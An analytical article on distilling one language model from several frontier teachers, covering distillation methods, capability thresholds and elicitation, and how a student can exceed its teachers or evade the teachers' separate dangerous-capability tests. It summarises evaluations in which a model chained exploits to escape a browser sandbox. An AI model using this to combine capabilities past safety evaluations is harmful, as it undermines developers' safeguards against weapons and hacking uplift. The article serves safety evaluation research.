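# Capability composition when one AI model learns from several frontier models

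## Distillation, teachers and dangerous-capability thresholds

Distillation trains one AI model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers mostly use it to make a small, cheap model behave like a large, expensive one, but a laboratory can also train one student on answers from several leading models with different strengths. American companies have accused Chinese developers of training on their models' answers without permission.

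A laboratory might train a student model on text from two teachers, one strong in coding and the other in biology. Suppose each teacher's developer has tested its model for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and found it below the level at which the developer's own rules call for stronger safeguards. Those results would make testing the student unnecessary if it could never do better on any task than the better of its teachers. But if the student can combine one teacher's coding with the other's biology, it might manage a task that neither teacher could, and neither teacher's test would have revealed this.

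### How a student learns from a teacher

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean named the method distillation in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). Averaging the predictions of many separately trained networks nearly always beats using a single network, but running all of them for every user takes too much computation. Rich Caruana and his collaborators had already shown that a single small model could acquire the knowledge of such a group, and Hinton and his co-authors looked for a better way to transfer it.

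Their idea was to train the student on more of the teacher's output than its final answer. A network that classifies images gives every possible label a probability. For a photograph of a BMW, ordinary training uses only the correct label, "BMW". But a trained network also gives some wrong labels far more probability than others. It may give "garbage truck" a tiny probability, yet one many times larger than it gives "carrot". These ratios contain information about which things resemble each other, and a student trained on the full list of probabilities, called "soft targets", learns this along with the right answer.

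The difficulty is that a confident teacher gives wrong labels probabilities so close to zero that they barely affect training. Hinton and colleagues solved this with a setting they call temperature. A network first computes a raw score, or logit, $z_i$ for each label $i$, and then turns the scores into probabilities:

$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

In normal use the temperature $T$ is 1, and a higher value flattens the distribution. Suppose the logits for BMW, garbage truck and carrot are 10, 4 and 0 (invented numbers). At $T=1$ the probabilities are about 99.7%, 0.25% and 0.005%. At $T=5$ they are about 70%, 21% and 9%, so the student can learn from the probabilities of the wrong answers too. The student trains at the same raised temperature and returns to $T=1$ afterwards. At very high temperatures, training amounts to matching each of the student's logits to the teacher's.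 At lower temperatures, it largely ignores the most negative logits, which can help because they may be mostly noise.

The developer does not need to know the right answers, because the teacher's output can be the student's only training target on unlabelled examples. So a laboratory with few biologists can train a student on biology, as long as it can think of questions to ask. Where correct labels exist, the training objective can include a second term for matching them, and the 2015 paper recommends giving that term the smaller weight.

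A language model fits the same scheme. It writes text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one, and at each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Every step is thus a small classification problem. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026), a paper on training models that operate websites, gives a general objective that, written out in full, is

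$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y)}\Big[\sum_i \sum_v t_i(v)\,\log\frac{t_i(v)}{s_i(v)}\Big]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over prompts $x$ and the texts $y$ that follow them. The teacher and the student assign probabilities $t_i(v)$ and $s_i(v)$ to token $v$ at position $i$ of the text, given the prompt and all earlier tokens. The inner sum, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the student's distribution is from the teacher's and is zero when the two agree. Variants of distillation differ in where $y$ comes from and in the measure of distance they use.

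Often the developer has no probabilities at all, only the teacher's finished answers. Training then consists of showing the student each prompt with the teacher's answer and adjusting it to make that answer more likely. Kim and Rush introduced this form, sequence-level distillation, in 2016. *SODA* (2026), a paper on learning from closed models, gives its objective as

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y)}\big[\log p_S(y \mid x)\big]$$

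with $y$ now an answer that the teacher wrote and $p_S(y \mid x)$ the probability that the student gives to the whole of it. Less information comes through per example. Where the teacher hesitated between two words at 60% and 35%, the text contains one of them and no trace of the other. In principle repetition makes up for this. If the developer samples the same prompt again and again, the frequencies of the answers approach the teacher's probabilities, and the average of this loss equals the divergence between teacher and student plus a constant that the student cannot influence. Text and probabilities therefore lead to the same ideal student, but it can take a great deal more text to get near it.

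In on-policy distillation, the student writes the answer itself and the teacher scores it token by token. Training then makes a token more likely if the teacher gives it a higher probability than the student does, and less likely if the teacher gives it a lower one. *MOPD* (Ma, Wei and colleagues, 2026) explains that this helps because the student trains on the kind of text it will produce in use, whereas a student that sees only polished teacher answers may, when writing on its own, drift into situations its training never covered.

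### What a closed model exposes

Most of the strongest models are closed. Customers send prompts to the company's servers and get text back, but the company keeps the model itself. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical handbook, notes that most frontier models do not expose their logits. Some interfaces can optionally return the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens, but Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models through its own cloud, listed that option as unsupported for reasoning models of the o3 and o4-mini generation.

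The text is also incomplete because the companies withhold most of their models' reasoning. Current models usually reason through a problem at length before they answer, and this reasoning is valuable training material. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025) cites several recent projects that train students on a teacher's reasoning to improve the students' own. According to *Reasoning models*, a page in OpenAI's developer documentation, customers pay for the reasoning tokens but cannot see them through the interface. Anthropic returns at most a summary of its Claude models' reasoning, and many of these models omit even the summary by default.

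For the laboratory with two closed teachers, these limits rule out most of the methods above. It cannot use soft targets or standard on-policy distillation, because the first requires the teacher's probabilities and the second requires the teacher's probability for each token of the student's text, which closed teachers don't provide. *SODA* and *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* both try to recover part of the benefit from text alone. The laboratory can still train on the teachers' written answers, but *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* points out that text mixes the teacher's decisions, such as which button on a web page to click, with its phrasing and tone. A small student has to learn both, so it spends part of its training on style that is irrelevant to the skill. Teachers from different companies presumably have different styles, which the student would also have to learn.

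The laboratory still decides what to ask, how often to ask it, and which answers to keep, within the limits of its budget and the provider's safeguards.

Weight merging also makes one model out of several, but it combines their weights, the numbers that training adjusts, instead of using their outputs. The simplest method takes models that began as copies of the same model and received different further training, and averages their weights number by number. Task arithmetic is more selective. It subtracts the starting model's weights $\theta_0$ from those of each descendant to get a "task vector" that records what the further training changed, then adds these vectors back to the starting model in chosen proportions: $\theta = \theta_0 + \lambda_1(\theta_1-\theta_0) + \lambda_2(\theta_2-\theta_0)$. Neither method requires additional training, as Ma and colleagues note in their survey of the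 field. Both require access to the weights, and the models must have the same shape and a shared origin, because a given position in one network need not correspond to anything in particular in an unrelated one. A laboratory can therefore merge its own models, or openly published ones, if they share an ancestor, but it cannot merge two rivals' closed models and has to train on text they produce to combine them.

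### Evaluations, thresholds and elicitation

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could help cause severe harm, for instance in hacking or biology. A capability threshold is a level of measured dangerous capability at which a developer must strengthen its safeguards, under its own policy or under a law.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI does not deploy a model at the High level until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the associated risks. A model at the Critical level also needs safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans to release it. For hacking, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) sets out two conditions, either of which puts a model at Critical. The first is that the model can, without human help, find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and write working attacks on them, at every level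 of severity. The second is that it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from start to finish, given only the goal.

In early August 2026, OpenAI was testing a model called Astra. It announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, based on strong early results, it could no longer rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. It had placed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at High. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, but continued testing. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark that asks a model to write attacks on known flaws. Because a model's training data may include known flaws, OpenAI built a second version from 20 serious flaws made public more recently in V8, a JavaScript engine. While working on these, Astra found and used two other flaws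 that nobody had reported. Experts then tested it on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. In the browser, it assembled a chain of attacks that broke out of the protected environment and ran commands on the host machine. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user administrator privileges.

On September 1, OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold, and two days later it released the model with added protections (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026). Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the company was revising its safety framework.

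Two features of this example matter for the two-teacher case. First, OpenAI has no score at which a model becomes Critical, and its staff made a judgement based on both benchmark results and what the experts had seen. Second, the threshold covers a whole piece of work, from finding a flaw to finishing an attack. The higher of the two chemical and biological thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also covers a whole piece of work. It concerns a model that would let a well-funded team take a new weapon from design to deployment without recruiting one of the few world-leading specialists the team would otherwise need. A model that is good at most of the steps but fails at one can stay below such a threshold, and two models can both stay below it while failing at different steps.

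The premise of the opening case does not hold for every leading model, since Astra is openly above a threshold for hacking. A laboratory could still pair Astra with another teacher and ask the same question about biology.

Any such verdict depends on elicitation, which is how hard the testers tried to bring out what the model can do through prompting, tools and fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples). A model may fail a test because it lacks the ability or because the testers failed to bring it out. Two basic techniques are chain-of-thought prompting, which has the model write out its reasoning before it answers, and best-of-N, which draws several answers and keeps the best. In the October 2024 entry of its public policy history, Anthropic (2026) concedes that some of its evaluations lacked these two techniques. The company thought the risk of a large underestimate was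 low, and it began to track such gaps. Scores also depend on the tester's access. The scores OpenAI published for Astra come from a version with special access for security work, while ordinary users get a more restricted one.

"Below the threshold" thus means that a particular group of people, with particular tools and limited time, did not get the model to reach that level. This complicates comparisons between a student and its teachers, because distillation is usually a form of fine-tuning, which can also elicit abilities a model already has. When a student does something its teachers failed to do in testing, it may have gained a new ability. But a teacher may have had the ability and the testers missed it, or the student may have had it before seeing any of the teachers' text and the training only brought it out.

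### Three routes past the teachers

A student can exceed its teachers in three ways, and the teachers' test results predict some of these much better than others. In denoising, the teachers' errors cancel out, as when three teachers each get different questions wrong and the student learns the answer that most of them give. In selection, the student follows the teacher that is good at each kind of input, so it acquires one teacher's coding ability and another's knowledge of biology. In composition, the student combines knowledge or skills from two teachers to solve a task that neither could solve, such as a biology problem that also requires writing the right program.

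## What it means for a student to exceed its teachers

A student can score higher on average than each of its teachers without solving any problem that none of them could solve. Whether it "exceeds" them therefore depends on the standard of comparison.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, proposed a formal definition after a model they had trained on human chess games reached a higher rating than any of the players. They wrote it for human experts, but it fits teacher models equally well. A student transcends its teachers if

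$$R_{p_{\text{test}}}(\hat f) > \max_{i} R_{p_{\text{test}}}(f_i), \qquad R_{p_{\text{test}}}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{test}}}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim f(\cdot \mid x)}\,[\,r(x,y)\,]$$

Here $f_1, \dots, f_k$ are the $k$ teachers and $\hat f$ is the student. Each is a function that takes an input $x$, such as a question, and assigns a probability to every possible output $y$. The reward $r(x,y)$ measures how good that output is, for example 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The inner average is over the answers a model might give to one input, and the outer average is over the inputs the tester draws from the test distribution $p_{\text{test}}$. With rewards of 0 and 1, $R$ is the model's expected score, and the student has to beat the highest expected score of any single teacher.

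The tester chooses $p_{\text{test}}$, and that choice can decide the verdict. Suppose two teachers and a student take a coding benchmark and a biology benchmark, with these invented scores:

| | Coding | Biology | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher A | 80 | 40 | 60 |
| Teacher B | 50 | 70 | 60 |
| Student | 72 | 66 | 69 |

On a test that weights the two subjects equally, the student outscores its teachers by nine points, although it is not the best at either subject. If 80% of the questions are about coding, teacher A scores 72 and the student 70.8. If only 10% are, teacher B scores 68 and the student 66.6. The student scores highest only when coding makes up between about 15% and 76% of the test.

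### Five yardsticks

The best teacher's average score, 60 in the example, is the easiest standard to beat. The teacher envelope is higher because it uses the highest teacher score on each benchmark. Those scores are 80 for coding and 70 for biology, which average 75, and the student falls six points short. Anyone with access to both teachers could reach 75 without any training by sending coding questions to A and biology questions to B. In practice, the envelope may be only slightly above the best single model. *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports a weighted score of 0.796 when the best configuration is chosen for each of four benchmarks, compared with 0.776 for the best single configuration.

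The teacher union is the set of problems that at least one teacher can solve, and it can be much larger than the envelope. Suppose each benchmark has 100 problems, and teacher A solves 80 of the coding problems while teacher B solves 50. The coding union is 80 if A also solves everything B solves, and 100 if B solves all 20 problems that A fails. By the same reasoning, the biology union is between 70 and 100. If the teachers' failures are independent, the expected unions are 90 for coding and 82 for biology, an average of 86. A student that solved exactly the problems in these two unions would beat the envelope by 11 points without solving any problem that both teachers failed.

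Real models' answers vary between attempts, so "can solve" is a matter of probability. Chen (2026), in *When Strong Reasoners Join the Pool*, separates two quantities that a count of solved problems mixes up. If teacher $m$ solves problem $i$ with probability $p_{im}$, then asking the best teacher for that problem once succeeds with probability $\max_m p_{im}$. Asking every teacher once and keeping any correct answer succeeds with probability $1 - \prod_m (1 - p_{im})$, if their failures are independent. For two teachers that each solve a problem half the time, these are 50% and 75%. But asking one of them twice also gives 75%, so the higher figure need not mean that the teachers have different capabilities.

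Chen found almost exactly this on 500 competition mathematics problems. The best of three open models scored 96.1%, and an ideal choice of model for each problem gave 97.4%. Asking all three once gave 97.99%, as did asking the smallest model three times. Two of the models scored above 96%, though, so this benchmark left little room for a difference to show. In *The Capability Frontier*, Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026) compared 21 models on 16 benchmarks. The top model on each benchmark averaged 82.4%, and choosing the best model for each problem raised this to 88.8%. The second figure is corrected for luck, because picking whichever model did best in a few tries partly picks the luckiest one. They found that this effect could inflate accuracy by up to 8.7%. Most of the team work at Martian, a company whose business is routing questions between models.

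*The Routing Plateau* (2026) reports larger gaps, with the ideal choice beating the best single model by 11.4 to 37.2 points on five benchmarks. The paper also tested nine models on 5,000 questions, ten times each, and counted a model as right on a question if most of its answers were correct. The ideal choice scored nearly as well as before, so much of the difference between those models was real. Even a real gap may be impossible to close, however. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) points out that the gap proves only that some model has the right answer, and there may be no rule that can tell in advance which one. A student trained on all the models' text has a similar problem when the models disagree.

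A person using all the teachers together can do more than choose between their answers, because one model can work on another's output. The Japanese company Sakana AI built a search method that lets several models take turns at a problem. Its paper *Inference-Time Scaling and Collective Intelligence for Frontier AI* reports that a combination of o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 clearly outperformed each of the three alone on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of abstract puzzles. VentureBeat describes one puzzle on which o4-mini gave a wrong answer and the other two models found and corrected the error. According to The Decoder, only a combination of models reached the right answer in several cases, so joint use can go beyond the union of what the models solve individually.

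Sakana AI now sells this as a product called Fugu. According to the *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* (2026), the basic version picks one outside model for each input, while Fugu-Ultra has several models work on the same input and combines the results. Someone who already has all the teachers gains no new capability from a student that falls short of such a system, though the student may be cheaper to run or lack the teachers' safeguards.

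The last yardstick is a task that no teacher solves under strong elicitation. It is the hardest of the five if the elicitation includes letting the teachers work together. It applies to particular tasks rather than a total, so a student can pass it with unimpressive scores. In the example, the table leaves open the possibility that B's 50 correct coding answers are all among A's 80, in which case the student's 72 could include all 20 problems that both teachers missed. Dangerous-capability thresholds also concern particular tasks, so a student whose average is below the envelope could still cross one that neither teacher had crossed.

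### What separates denoising, selection and composition

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang et al., 2025) defines the three routes past the teachers by two assumptions about the data. The first is that all the teachers answer the same mix of inputs, and the second is that every test input had some chance of appearing in training (it lies in the support of the training distribution). The paper calls composition "skill generalization".

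| Route | Do the teachers answer the same mix of inputs? | Could the test inputs appear in training? |
|---|---|---|
| Denoising | Yes | Yes |
| Selection | No | Yes |
| Composition | No | No |

The assumptions matter because imitation alone is not enough for a student to exceed its teachers. If A and B each supply half of the training text on both subjects, a student that reproduces this mixture perfectly will score halfway between them, at 65 in coding and 55 in biology. Its average is 60, the same as theirs. Zhang and colleagues proved that, in general, a perfect copy of an equal mixture earns the average of the teachers' rewards, which cannot be higher than the best teacher's reward.

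In denoising, the student escapes this limit by always giving its most probable answer instead of drawing answers at random from what it has learned. Developers bring this about by setting the temperature close to zero. The result amounts to a majority vote of the teachers, which helps when they make different mistakes.

In selection, the teacher that is better at a subject supplies more of the text on it. If that teacher supplies three quarters of the text, a student that only imitates scores 72.5 and 62.5 on the two subjects, and its average is higher than either teacher's. A laboratory that picks its own teachers can arrange this deliberately, whereas Abreu and colleagues were thinking of human writers, who tend to write more about what they know.

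Composition needs something else, because the training text doesn't contain the answer. Abreu and colleagues used facts about invented people and places. Suppose one teacher has learned that Glimmerhold died in Galadron Abyss, and another has learned that Morrathis Voidstrider governs that place. Neither teacher can answer who governs the place where Glimmerhold died, but a student that has learned both facts might be able to.

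The routes are less distinct than they appear in the table. Zhang and colleagues analyse teachers that each know one region of the inputs and guess at random elsewhere, with every teacher answering questions from every region. This counts as denoising because the teachers share the same inputs. But the student also gains each teacher's special knowledge, as in selection, because the random guesses scatter over many answers and the one knowledgeable teacher makes the correct answer the most common. This fails if the teachers that don't know the answer share a misconception and outvote the one that does. The student then needs training text weighted towards the right teacher.

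In chess, nearly every position after about move 15 is new. If every new position counted as composition, most of a game would qualify even when the student combines nothing. Zhang and colleagues respond that their model represents similar positions in similar ways, which lets it apply what it learned to positions it has not seen. Language has the same problem, because almost any long prompt is new word for word. The practical test is whether the training text covered that kind of question, though people can disagree about what counts as the same kind. It is safer to reserve "composition" for tasks that need something from two teachers and that neither could solve.

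Even then, a task's category can depend on how the student answers. If the student first writes "Galadron Abyss" and then names its governor, each step is a question that one of the teachers could have answered. Abreu and colleagues say that writing out the intermediate step turns composition into selection. Since current models usually reason in writing before they answer, much of what looks like composition may be a series of selections. A person with access to both teachers could do the same by asking one for the place and the other for its governor, so a student that succeeds this way exceeds the union but not joint use. In a longer task, the hard part may be finding the right steps, and the teachers' text may not show how to do that.

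Abreu and colleagues acknowledge that their taxonomy leaves out "skill discovery", in which a student develops a skill that none of its sources had. Their framework also treats the teachers as the student's only source. In practice, developers usually train a student on a large part of the internet before training it on any teacher's text, and they may train it further by rewarding correct answers. Some of the student's abilities will come from this other training.

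### Absent and unelicited abilities

Distillation can bring out a student's latent ability or teach it a new one. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) points out that the student can start from the same score and improve in either case, so we may not be able to tell which will happen from its behaviour before training. The difference matters in practice because a latent ability may take very little data and computing power to bring out.

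Repeated attempts offer a partial test. Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, distinguish a model's accuracy, its average chance of success in one try, from its capability, the average chance of at least one success in $k$ tries:

$$\text{Acc} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i, \qquad \text{Cap}_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(1-(1-p_i)^k\big)$$

where $N$ is the number of questions and $p_i$ the chance of solving question $i$ in one try. In their example, one model solves three questions with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.003, while another has a probability of 0.5 on each. The first is more accurate, at 60% against 50%. But over 256 tries it solves the third question only about 54% of the time, so its capability is 85%, against practically 100% for the other. A student can thus beat a teacher in single attempts and still be less likely to solve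 the hardest problems when both get many.

No number of failures proves that an ability is absent. After 256 tries without a success, Kim and colleagues can say with 95% confidence only that the chance of success is below about 1.2% per try. Successes can also mislead. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) note that even random tokens would eventually produce a solution given an astronomical number of tries, and that a model may guess a numerical answer after faulty reasoning. They therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest questions in one mathematics benchmark. Their base model (the model before further training) had answered 25 of these questions correctly, and 24 of them had at least one sound solution.

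Yue and colleagues used this method to compare two kinds of training. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded models for correct answers, made them more likely to succeed in one try, but the base models overtook them when both had enough tries. Distillation from DeepSeek-R1 raised a 7-billion-parameter model's success rate at every number of tries, which suggests that the student gained something it had lacked. The finding on reinforcement learning is disputed. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that well-ordered training can extend what the base model can solve, and cites other studies that found similar gains.

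Kim and colleagues then asked what the distilled students were learning. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a stronger teacher's solutions, but only to questions the student had already solved at least once in 256 tries. Its accuracy on a standard mathematics test rose from 60% to 68%, but with many tries it did no better than before. A published student of the same size, trained on 800,000 DeepSeek-R1 responses, solved 70% of the problems from a 2025 competition within 256 tries. The base model solved 56.7% and did not improve even with 512 tries. Kim and colleagues conclude that distillation widens the range of problems a student can solve only when it brings new knowledge. But the published student also trained on at least 25 times as much text, which could explain part of the difference. Both students were small, and the tests covered only mathematics.

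To show that a student has a new ability, testers would have to give its teachers and its own starting model many attempts at the same task. They would also have to vary the tools, because a model may fail every attempt simply for lack of a tool it needs. Sakana AI's Fugu report argues that capability depends on both the model and the software through which it acts.

The value of a rare success depends on whether the user can recognise it. Someone who wants a working attack on a program can run every attempt and keep the one that works, so a model that succeeds once in 300 tries may be nearly as useful as one that always succeeds. In biology, checking a single answer can take weeks in a laboratory. A student that raised the success rate on such problems from one in 300 to one in two would be far more dangerous than its teachers, even though they could already solve them occasionally.

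## How much frontier models differ, and what averaging their errors gains

A second teacher model helps a student model only if it gets something right that the first gets wrong. Benchmark scores suggest that leading models differ less in this way than their developers' advertising might imply, because a model that does well on one test usually does well on most others.

### The general capability factor

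Researchers measure this pattern with principal component analysis. They start from a table of scores with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. The first component is the weighted sum of the benchmarks that captures the most variation between models, the second captures the most of what remains, and so on. The first component would explain all of the variation if models differed only in being better or worse at everything, while each component would explain only a small share if the benchmarks measured unrelated abilities.

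In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) applied this method to 77 models from 21 families, using tests of general knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming, truthfulness and multilingual ability. The first component was roughly an average of all the tests and explained nearly 80% of the variation. The second emphasised mathematics and programming, and the third mainly programming. Together, the three explained about 97%. A formula fitted to weaker models also predicted GPT-4's performance on complex agent tasks from its scores on simpler tests alone.

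Later estimates of the first component's share vary widely. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) found 90% for 19 models on five benchmarks, and cites an earlier study that found 66% for 591 models. The research group Epoch AI combines 39 benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In its *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component explains about half the variation. The *ADELE technical blog*, which accompanies a method for evaluating AI, criticizes such studies for disagreeing on the number of factors, since one found three and another found only one. It attributes the conflict to the choice of tests and models.

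Correlations between benchmarks depend heavily on which models are compared. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks, and it was nearly as high for benchmarks from different categories (0.68) as for those from the same category (0.79). But the group warns that including models released years apart raises the correlations, because such models will rank in much the same order on almost any test. A laboratory choosing teachers would not consider a model from 2023, so these figures may overstate how consistently its candidates would rank.

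To illustrate the size of this effect with invented numbers, suppose models' general ability has a standard deviation of 15 points, and each model's score on a given benchmark typically deviates from its general ability by 5 points. General ability then explains $15^2/(15^2+5^2)$, or 90%, of the variation in scores. If we keep only the leading models, whose general ability varies by perhaps 2 points, that share falls to $2^2/(2^2+5^2)$, or 14%. The models' strengths on particular benchmarks explain the other 86%, even though they are no larger than before.

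Leading models are this close together. In the spring of 2026, Epoch AI put GPT-5.5 at 158.2 on its index, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at 156.6 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 at 156.2, each with an uncertainty range more than ten points wide. Krakauer also found that the general factor weakened over time. On four benchmarks, its share fell from 92% among models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64% among those released after September 2024, when models trained to reason at length appeared. The later group contained only four models, too few to confirm the change statistically.

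### What the general factor leaves out

Epoch AI found a second component in its data, though it was barely distinguishable from noise. Tasks such as operating a computer had high weights on this component, while vision and very hard mathematics had negative weights. The five highest-scoring models were all Claude models from Anthropic and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, so Epoch AI called the component "Claudiness".

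To look at such strengths directly, Epoch AI recalculates a model's score from the benchmarks in one subject. As Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains, the index predicts a score from three numbers: how capable the model is ($C$), how hard the benchmark is ($D$), and a slope $a$ that sets how sharply scores rise with capability. The prediction is

$$\frac{1}{1+\exp(-a\,(C-D))}$$

so a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. For a subject score, the group holds each benchmark's $D$ and $a$ fixed and fits $C$ again using only that subject's results. By this measure, Claude models have done better at software engineering than their general scores predict, and worse at mathematics (Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026)). The mathematics gap may be closing, since Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were both within one point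 of their general scores.

Whether differences like these help a student depends on why the general factor exists. In what Epoch AI calls a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on all kinds of tasks, and developers can't raise individual skills separately. The strongest teacher would then be the strongest at nearly everything, and a weaker one would have little to add. In Epoch AI's alternative, a "contingent" world, abilities are separate, and scores rise together because developers invest in all of them at once. A student could then learn from each teacher the skills its developer had invested in. Benchmark scores look much the same in both worlds, but Epoch AI takes Claude's profile as weak evidence for the contingent one.

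Models could differ greatly in one dangerous ability even if a general factor explains nearly all the variation in their benchmark scores. In an analysis of 39 equally weighted benchmarks, each contributes 1/39, or 2.6%, of the total variation. The general factor could therefore explain up to 97% even if one benchmark measured an ability unrelated to all the rest.

Hacking is close to this case, because Epoch AI's general index includes almost no cybersecurity benchmarks. The group has since built a separate cyber index with 34 more. Using an earlier version with about fifteen, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in hacking ability (90% interval: 3 to 13 months), while GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. Some of Mythos's lead may reflect general ability, since the estimate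 compares its hacking scores with those of other models and not with its own scores in other subjects. The lead was also uneven within hacking. Mythos was clearly better at writing attacks on known flaws, but Epoch AI could not establish how much better it was at finding new ones. An attacker needs both skills, so two teachers with similar overall hacking scores could still complement each other.

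### How often models make the same mistake

Two models that each score 80% may fail on the same fifth of the questions or on entirely different ones. Researchers compare the models' answers question by question to tell these cases apart.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models choose the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions, using 349 models on one public leaderboard and 71 on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same answer 42% of the time on the first leaderboard and 60% on the second. Picking at random among the wrong options would give about 13% and 33%. Even unrelated models would tend to agree more often than that, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. But agreement was higher between models from the same company or with the same architecture, which tempting options alone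 wouldn't explain. It was also higher for more accurate models, even after the researchers controlled for these shared features. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached the same conclusion about accuracy with a different measure. Accurate models agree often simply because they are both right, so the measure subtracts the agreement that accuracy alone would produce:

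$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the chance that the two models give the same answer, calculated from the probabilities they assign to each option. $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the chance that two independent models would agree if they were as accurate as these two. Suppose two models each give the correct option an average probability of 90% on questions with four options. Independent models would agree $0.9^2 + 0.1^2/3$, or about 81%, of the time. If the two real models agree 88% of the time, $\kappa_p$ is about 0.36. A value of 0 would mean independence, and 1 would mean complete agreement.

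Researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group that came from other developers. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes. Answers were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so difficulty does not explain the trend.

Similarity also affects what a student learns. Goel and colleagues trained students of 7 to 9 billion parameters on labels from teachers of 1 to 3 billion that had already been trained on the task. Across 12 pairs of models and 15 language tasks, students improved more when their mistakes had been less like the teacher's. The correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85, but it weakened to −0.35 after controlling for the accuracy gap between teacher and student. These were small models doing simple tasks, but the result suggests that a laboratory should compare a teacher's errors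 with those of its own model as well as those of the other teachers.

More recent measurements show that the overlap has persisted. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 15 models from nine providers and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.46 on a mixture of easier benchmarks and 0.38 on a harder one. On the easier mixture, the correlation was 0.53 between models from the same provider and 0.46 between models from different providers. Choosing teachers from different providers therefore makes their errors only a little more independent.

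Pairwise correlations do not determine how often all the models fail together. Chen expanded the comparison to 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 330 competition mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 17 problems (5.2%), while a standard statistical model based on the pairwise correlations predicted about 2%. Apparently, all the models fail on some problems for a shared reason. But the best model scored only 84%, whereas open models in *When Strong Reasoners Join the Pool* scored above 96% on a similar set, so Chen's set-up or grading may account for some of these failures.

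Multiple-choice tests can make models look more complementary than they are, because with enough models and only four options, at least one will probably guess correctly. Chen gave many models the same 79 graduate-level science questions in two forms. With multiple-choice options, each question was answered correctly by at least one model. When the models had to write their own answers, they all got the same 10 questions wrong. The written-answer results are more relevant to dangerous capabilities, because an attacker has no list of options to choose from.

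### How a student averages out errors

A student can still gain from several teachers to the extent that their errors are independent. Suppose three teachers answer the same question, two with "copper" and one with "zinc". A student that learns to imitate all three equally will answer "copper" two thirds of the time at a temperature of 1, and almost always at a temperature near 0.

Now suppose each of the three teachers is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. At least two are right with probability

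$$0.7^3 + 3 \times 0.7^2 \times 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784$$

A student that always follows the majority is therefore right 78.4% of the time, 8.4 points more than any of its teachers. If all three teachers make identical errors, the student stays at 70%. If they give identical answers on half the questions and answer independently on the rest, the student reaches 74.2%.

Wrong answers do less harm when they differ. If only one teacher is right and the other two give different wrong answers, the vote is a three-way tie, and picking at random is right a third of the time. If wrong answers never coincided, the student would reach 84.7%. But models tend to make the same mistake, which reduces the benefit of voting more than failing on the same questions would alone.

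Voting gains nothing with only two teachers, such as the coding teacher and the biology teacher in the opening example, if each teacher's answer to a given question never varies. Both are right 49% of the time, and exactly one is right 42% of the time. Picking one of their two answers at random in those cases adds 21 points, which brings the total to 70%, the same as one teacher alone.

Averaging can help even with a single teacher if its answers vary. Zhang and colleagues proved that if an expert usually gives the best answer but sometimes picks at random, a student trained on its output will outperform it at a low enough temperature. The right answer comes up more often than any particular wrong one, so it becomes the student's most probable answer. But a user could get the same improvement by asking the teacher many times and taking its most common answer. Neither method corrects a mistake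 that the teacher makes consistently.

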